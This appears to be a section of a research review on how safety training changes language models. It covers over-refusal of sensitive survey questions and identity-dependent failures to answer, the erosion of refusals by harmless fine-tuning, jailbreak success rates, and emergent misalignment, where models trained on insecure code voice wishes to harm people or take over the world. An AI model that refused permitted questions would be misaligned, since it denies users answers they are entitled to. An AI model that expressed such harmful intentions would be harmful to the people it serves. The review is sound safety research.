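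A user's stated identity may also affect whether a model gives a useful answer. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-12B to complete Wikipedia sentences on politics, religion, race and gender. The model failed to complete 7.5 percentage points more of them when the user claimed to be a Black man than when the user claimed to be a white man. The difference nearly disappeared when the user wrote in African-American English without stating an identity. The failures seem to depend mainly on the statement of identity, since the model gave 630 evasive replies when the user stated a Black identity, compared with 116 in the dialect condition and 95 when the user wrote standard English with no stated identity. Haq and Saldías instead describe the result as a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past safety training that reacts to explicit words. But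 safety training may not have caused the failures, because only 38 of the 1,743 were outright policy refusals and most of the rest were replies such as a request for the full prompt.

*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) shows the link to post-training more clearly. It put questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. Models that had completed post-training refused 23.9 percent of the time on 29 sensitive questions, about topics such as homosexuality and domestic violence, and 12.4 percent of the time on everyday questions. The paper also tested the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3 after each stage of post-training. The model's refusal rate on the sensitive questions rose from 9 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 19 percent after DPO and 36 percent after reinforcement learning.

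When OLMo did answer, its answers matched the survey results at least as well after the later training stages as before. When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues measured the probabilities it gave to the survey's answer options. On average, these were slightly closer to what people in the country had said than the models' stated answers were. The training had hidden this knowledge without erasing it, much as DPO left GPT-2's swearing neurons in place. GPT-5 had almost no excess refusals on the sensitive questions and answered them most accurately, so a developer can avoid this loss.

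To address the problem at its source, Xu and colleagues recommend changing how annotators label toxic text, and training classifiers in ways that tolerate biased labels. They acknowledge that better annotation can cost more and that the training methods available in 2021 were far from perfect.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for a loss of general ability caused by training a model to behave as people want. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. The reward model scored answers to customers' requests, so an update could damage an unrelated skill without lowering the policy's reward.

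The pretraining term in the objective limited such damage by also training the policy on several passages of pretraining text for every answer it wrote. This reduced the declines on all the affected tests and lifted the model above GPT-3 on sentence completion, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and some reading tests. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. Even at 100 times its usual strength, it did not fully reverse the declines, and it reduced the reward.

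The tax also depends on the size of the model. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that after training with human feedback, their smallest models scored worse on many tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights scored as well as before or better.

Researchers still measure such losses in 2026. Xie and colleagues' reasoning model lost about two-thirds of its reasoning score when it was trained on refusals written by others. Contrastive training has a smaller and less consistent effect. Llama 3 scored 39 percent on a test of elementary science after contrastive training, compared with 45 percent after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but Qwen 2.5 7B scored 59 percent on a harder science test, compared with 51 percent.

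Filtering the pretraining data can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering lowered its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage from 50 to 35 percent. But the filter discarded 78 percent of the documents, so it removed much harmless text along with the toxic text.

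Capability lost to safety training is harder to see in a commercial model, because post-training also teaches mathematics, programming and other skills. A finished model can outscore its base model and still be worse than it would have been without the safety training. To measure the difference, a developer would have to train a second version that left out only the safety data.

### Why the answers become more alike

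Preference training can make a model almost always produce what only a small majority of people prefer. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people prefer a limerick to a haiku in a birthday card, and the reference model writes the two equally often. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the limerick a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. When $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, the best policy writes limericks 60 percent of the time, which matches people's tastes. At 0.25 it writes them 84 percent of the time, and at 0.1, 98 percent. This happens even though the reward model is accurate, because the weak KL penalty that is used to make slurs very rare also reduces other outputs with lower rewards, including the haiku.

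A reward model can add to the problem by favouring typical text, as several of those that Christian, Kirk and colleagues tested did with common words. If the reward $r$ includes an extra $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this squares the reference model's probabilities before rescaling them. In the earlier example, "work" would become about 14 times as probable as "fun", instead of 3.7 times, even though people like both words equally.

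The loss matters most when someone needs many different attempts, as in Huo and colleagues' mathematics experiments. They addressed it by also training the model on some of its own less probable answers. A developer who used this method for general conversation would first have to remove the unwanted answers among them, because successfully suppressing unwanted answers makes them less probable too.

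Users and companies can often restore some variety themselves by raising the temperature, a number by which the program divides every logit before applying the softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. For example, the best policy at a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives "fun" a probability of 0.198 and "crap" 0.012. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of "fun" to 0.27, but also increases that of "crap" to 0.066, more than five times its previous level.

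## Does the suppression survive later fine-tuning?

Many companies and hobbyists train a finished model further for purposes such as answering customers' questions or writing better German. Even if their training data contains nothing harmful, the tuned model can start producing text that the original developer trained it to avoid.

### Why harmless data can undo safety training

When DPO made GPT-2 swear less, it barely changed the weights and left the neurons that promote swear words in place. Another small change to the weights can therefore reverse the effect. Later fine-tuning lowers the loss only on the new examples. If these include no toxic prompts or harmful requests, an update that happens to make insults more likely doesn't raise the loss, so the training doesn't correct it.

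In the invented example, reinforcement learning at a $\beta$ of 0.5 lowered the probability of "crap" from 0.32 to 0.012. If later training undid half of the change in each logit, the probability would rise to 0.073, about six times as high.

Refusals are also fragile because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response. In an ordinary question-and-answer dataset, nearly every response starts by answering the question. Training on such data makes the model more likely to start this way and less likely to start with "I cannot". The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so some of this change carries over to harmful requests.

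Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could make a model much easier to attack, while its general ability fell only slightly. They traced refusals to a few directions in the weights, which link the network's internal state to its output. The harmless training disrupted this link, mainly in the MLPs near the output. Training on a few safety examples could restore the refusals, which suggests that the internal representations needed for refusal remained.

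*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a broader explanation, that tuned models are "elastic" and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. The theory treats training as data compression, in which the pretraining text influences the model much more than the alignment data because there is vastly more of it. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models trained on more aligned data behaved better at first but got worse faster when researchers fine-tuned them on bad data. That experiment trained directly against the earlier alignment, so it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on harmless data. Researchers have not settled on one cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible causes, including features of the new examples and how closely they resemble the alignment data.

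### Toxicity after ordinary fine-tuning

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) tested small models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on 2,400 prompts. Of these, 1,000 were a random sample from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 were severely toxic prompts from the same collection, and 400 were about race, gender, age or religion. Each model generated its most probable continuation of each prompt, up to 50 tokens long. A classifier identified the continuations that were abusive towards a group of people, so the toxicity rates don't cover ordinary swearing.

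The researchers then fine-tuned each developer's instruction-tuned model on Dolly, a public dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and, for each large matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA with a rank of 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. They trained for one pass through the data on a single modest processor.

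| Model | Base version | Developer's tuned version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' own tuning had made all four models with a public base version less toxic overall, but not on every subject. Meta's tuned Llama 2 gave toxic continuations to 15 of the 100 prompts about gender, compared with 7 for the base version.

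Fine-tuning on Dolly then made five of the six tuned models more toxic, by 2.5 to 7.7 percentage points. The exception was Llama 2, which had been the most toxic of the six before this step. Its toxicity changed too little for the researchers to call the difference credible.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the increase in toxicity and a way to tell them apart. If the models were forgetting their safety training, further tuning should return each one to the rate of its own base version. If they were picking up patterns from the new data, they should all end up at a similar rate. The results fit the second explanation somewhat better. The six models' toxicity rates started between 0.6 and 6.3 percent and ended between 5.8 and 8.8 percent, and Gemma 2B became more toxic than its own base version. With only six models and one training run each, this is weak evidence, and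 both causes may contribute.

The researchers also tested 12 versions that other people had tuned and shared on Hugging Face, a website for distributing models. Toxicity was hard to predict from a version's purpose. One version of Phi-3 gave toxic continuations 10.0 percent of the time, up from 3.5 percent, while another stayed at 3.9 percent. A customer-support version of Gemma 2B rose from 1.1 to 2.4 percent. On the severely toxic prompts, a German version of Llama 3.1 was less toxic than Meta's model and a Chinese version was more toxic. Versions meant to refuse less were not necessarily more toxic. The one built on Llama 2 had a rate of 10.0 percent, and the one built on Gemma 2 had a rate of only 0.8 percent.

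None of the 12 came with published safety results, so people who downloaded them had no warning of these differences.

### Does the training objective matter?

If new training data can undo safety training, a different way of training on it might do less damage. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. Besides supervised fine-tuning and DPO, they tried:

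- fine-tuning with a KL penalty towards the original model;
- conditional fine-tuning, which puts a control token such as "safe" before each prompt;
- inoculation prompting, which adds a request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates that behaviour with being asked for it;
- odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which fine-tunes on the preferred answer and also rewards the model for making it more probable than a rejected one.

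One study measured safety by how often five standard jailbreak prompts got a harmful answer. The training objectives gave similar results after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. The researchers report that the objectives diverged at 200,000 tokens and above, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO becoming vulnerable fastest. After 800,000 tokens of school mathematics, the attack success rate was 8.7 percent for ORPO and 9.3 percent for inoculation prompting. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5 percent for inoculation prompting.

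The averages across all amounts of training don't support such a clear ranking. On mathematics, supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest attack success rate, at 8.5 percent, and the KL penalty had the highest, at 11.5 percent. On law, all six objectives were between 11.8 and 12.3 percent, with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Only ORPO and DPO used pairs of safe and unsafe answers. This difference in data could explain ORPO's advantage, although DPO did not benefit from it.

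The researchers also gave the models questionnaires on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. After the most training, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed more with statements typical of these traits, while those trained with ORPO or a KL penalty did not change measurably. Toxicity scores stayed largely stable under most of the objectives. Training on correct solutions to mathematics problems can therefore shift one kind of unwanted behaviour without affecting another.

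### Why do studies of reasoning training disagree?

Several studies have found that training a model to reason makes it less safe unless the training also covers reasoning about safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reviews these studies and notes that few researchers had examined why this happens.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoided this loss. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 family on 1,418 harmful prompts before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by 24.8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2 points.

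They also offer a theoretical reason. Let $s$ be the probability that an answer is safe and $g$ the probability that it is correct. At the best possible policy, the change in average safety is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{\,g/\beta}$$

The covariance is zero if safe and unsafe answers are equally likely to be correct. When a user asks for a bomb recipe, a program that checks mathematics gives every answer a reward of zero. All the answers then have the same $w$, so their probabilities should not change.

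However, this result treats each prompt separately. In a real network, an update on a mathematics problem also changes the weights that process the bomb request, which is how harmless fine-tuning weakens safety. The case for verifiable rewards therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

Some results in those experiments differed from the average. Three of the trained models can be compared more closely because they started from the same chat model. The table gives their harmful answers on the largest set of prompts and their accuracy on a mathematics test.

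| Version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Harmful answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 81.6% |
| Verifiable rewards | 15.7% | 82.2% |
| Supervised: OpenThinker | 27.5% | 93.2% |
| Supervised: s1.1 | 50.3% | 91.6% |

The model trained with verifiable rewards stayed much safer than the two supervised ones, but it became more harmful on these prompts. Its harmfulness changed little on the four smaller sets. It also hardly improved at mathematics, so it may have stayed safe partly because the training changed it so little. Two smaller models trained with verifiable rewards improved at mathematics by 14 and 17 points without becoming much more harmful, but they started as base models, which had less safety training to lose.

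The training data also differed, since the supervised models learned from fixed answers, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning learns from its own. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, provide evidence that this difference matters. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in Dolly and in Alpaca, a similar dataset, and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than when they trained it on the original answers to the same questions. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the one trained on its own Dolly answers was slightly safer after one pass through the data but slightly less safe by the end of training.

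The gradient on the logits, $p - y$, helps explain this. If the tokens are sampled from the model's own probabilities, the gradient averages to zero, so at first the training has no overall direction. Reinforcement learning adds a direction by weighting each answer by its advantage, but it still only shifts probability among the model's existing answers.

To measure the effect of the method itself, researchers would need to train two copies of the same chat model on the same problems, one with each method, until both had improved equally at mathematics, and then compare their safety.

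### Problems with measuring the loss

Fraser and colleagues tested how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned two small models on Dolly and Alpaca five times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events in training such as the order of the data. They then tested every version on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made the models comply with substantially more of the requests in every case, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with between 73 and 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. A researcher who trained one model with a new safeguard and one without could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of the safeguard.

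A response can also count as compliance without being toxic. When a prompt asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law, the tuned Llama wrote a harmless sentence about the economy, which Perspective API scored 0.04 for toxicity, and the tuned Mistral wrote a list of obscene insults, which scored 0.90. The grader counted both as compliance. In another case, a model responded to the same prompt by rebuking the user in one attempt and writing racist abuse in another.

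A larger study by the same research group casts doubt on the graders' measurements. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions began answering everything in that format, including the unsafe requests. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. For one version of Qwen 3 8B trained on multiple-choice science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8 to 35.8 percent. That model had mostly lost the ability to write ordinary answers, which is a different fault from giving harmful ones.

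The choice of test prompts can also reverse the measured effect of fine-tuning on safety. After training on school mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

Findings differ on whether longer training makes the problem worse. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, harmfulness stayed high or kept rising over five passes through the data. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, it usually rose in the first one or two passes and then fell, and both 8-billion-parameter models ended up about as safe as they had started. This may be partly because the first study counted compliance, while the second mainly counted answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied both measures to a small Llama model trained on Alpaca, compliance rose with further training while harmfulness fell.

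### Emergent misalignment

The fine-tuning discussed so far used harmless data. Bad data on one narrow subject can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model begins to behave badly on subjects the data didn't cover. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from an ordinary loss of refusals, in which a model answers harmful questions. An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to innocent questions.

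Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model's answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this happened in about 20 percent of answers to eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards as interesting, and in 6 percent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

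Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 models with downloadable weights. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from the effect of fine-tuning in general. The copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. For that opening, the DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

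GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 other models did so in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in one of the two runs. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect.

Other researchers have found emergent misalignment in much smaller models, but often with different training data. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on insecure code did not cause it, while fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 42 percent of the model's answers misaligned. Small models may need more obviously harmful training data to show the effect.

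Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. One theory is that the base model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including malicious ones, and that the bad examples strengthen one of the malicious characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by identifying a few directions in a model's activations and removing them throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, and the answers became more coherent. Adding the same directions to an untouched model made it misaligned. Other theories emphasise the intention that the bad examples imply, or properties of the training process.

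### What reverses emergent misalignment?

Early results suggested that a little good data could quickly restore a misaligned model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found the same thing in *An Emergent Mirage*, where they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. About 40 sound examples were enough to sharply reduce misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

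But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the two similar in length, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model a second time. The experiment covers one model and mainly one dataset, but it suggests that some reported fixes depend on superficial features of the training text.

Steering a model's activations as it writes has partly reversed misalignment caused by fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Two methods of steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2 and 20.8 percent. On a separate test of honesty, the steered model did better than the original model had before this training.

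Misalignment may be easier to prevent. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most models had nearly mastered the task before they became misaligned. Stopping before that point retained 93 percent of the task performance on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this meant stopping after 8 of 40 steps. They could not save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3 percent of the usual value removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

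They identified the safe stopping point by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code, but a company that doesn't know its data is bad wouldn't have such a copy. They also treated a stopping point as safe when the two models showed no statistically significant difference, so they could have missed a small amount of misalignment.

All these percentages depend on a language model that judges the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

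### Safeguards for people who adapt models

Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing safety both before and after fine-tuning, even if the data looks harmless. According to the Canadian studies, one test is not enough. A developer should train with several random seeds if possible, use more than one set of prompts, and check that the answers still make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest measuring perplexity for this last check.

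Checking the training data for toxic text catches obviously bad examples but misses harmless-looking ones that weaken safety. Fraser and colleagues cite research in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most, and no toxicity filter would flag those. Newer methods instead estimate each example's effect on the model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* identifies examples that produce large gradients, those on which the aligned model's predictions differ most from the target answer.

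How the developer fine-tunes the model also affects how much of the suppression survives. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early loss of safety, as did ASAM, an optimisation method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Both protected the model less as the amount of fine-tuning grew. Developers can also add a few safety examples to the new data.

Developers can also correct the weights after training. SafeLoRA subtracts the base model's weights from the aligned model's to find the direction in which alignment moved them. It then adjusts the parts of the LoRA update that differ too much from this direction. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B trained for school mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version cut harmful answers from 6.9 to 3.2 percent, while accuracy fell from 68.5 to 67.8 percent. The safest version cut harmful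 answers to 2.5 percent, but its accuracy was only 49.7 percent. On Qwen 3 8B trained for science questions, the most accurate version was less accurate and more harmful than the model trained with ordinary LoRA, so developers still have to test the result.

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library that measures and repairs such damage. It is meant for the developer who did the fine-tuning, because that person has the training records. Its creators tested the repairs only on damage they had caused themselves. They don't know whether their advice on repairs works for models that someone else fine-tuned, or whether it holds through repeated fine-tuning.

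People who download an already tuned model are in a weaker position because they often lack a full account of how its maker trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) surveyed small models on Hugging Face and found about 2,700 versions derived from four originals. An organisation that wants to use one of these versions has to decide whether to deploy, reject or repair it. People can also remove safety training deliberately, which advice to well-meaning developers does not prevent.

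A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can add protections that its customers don't control. When Fraser and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's service, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. The researchers found a safety evaluation mentioned in the training log and suspect that OpenAI applied further safeguards during or after training. They could not see these safeguards, so the result shows that a provider can protect a tuned model but doesn't identify which measure worked.
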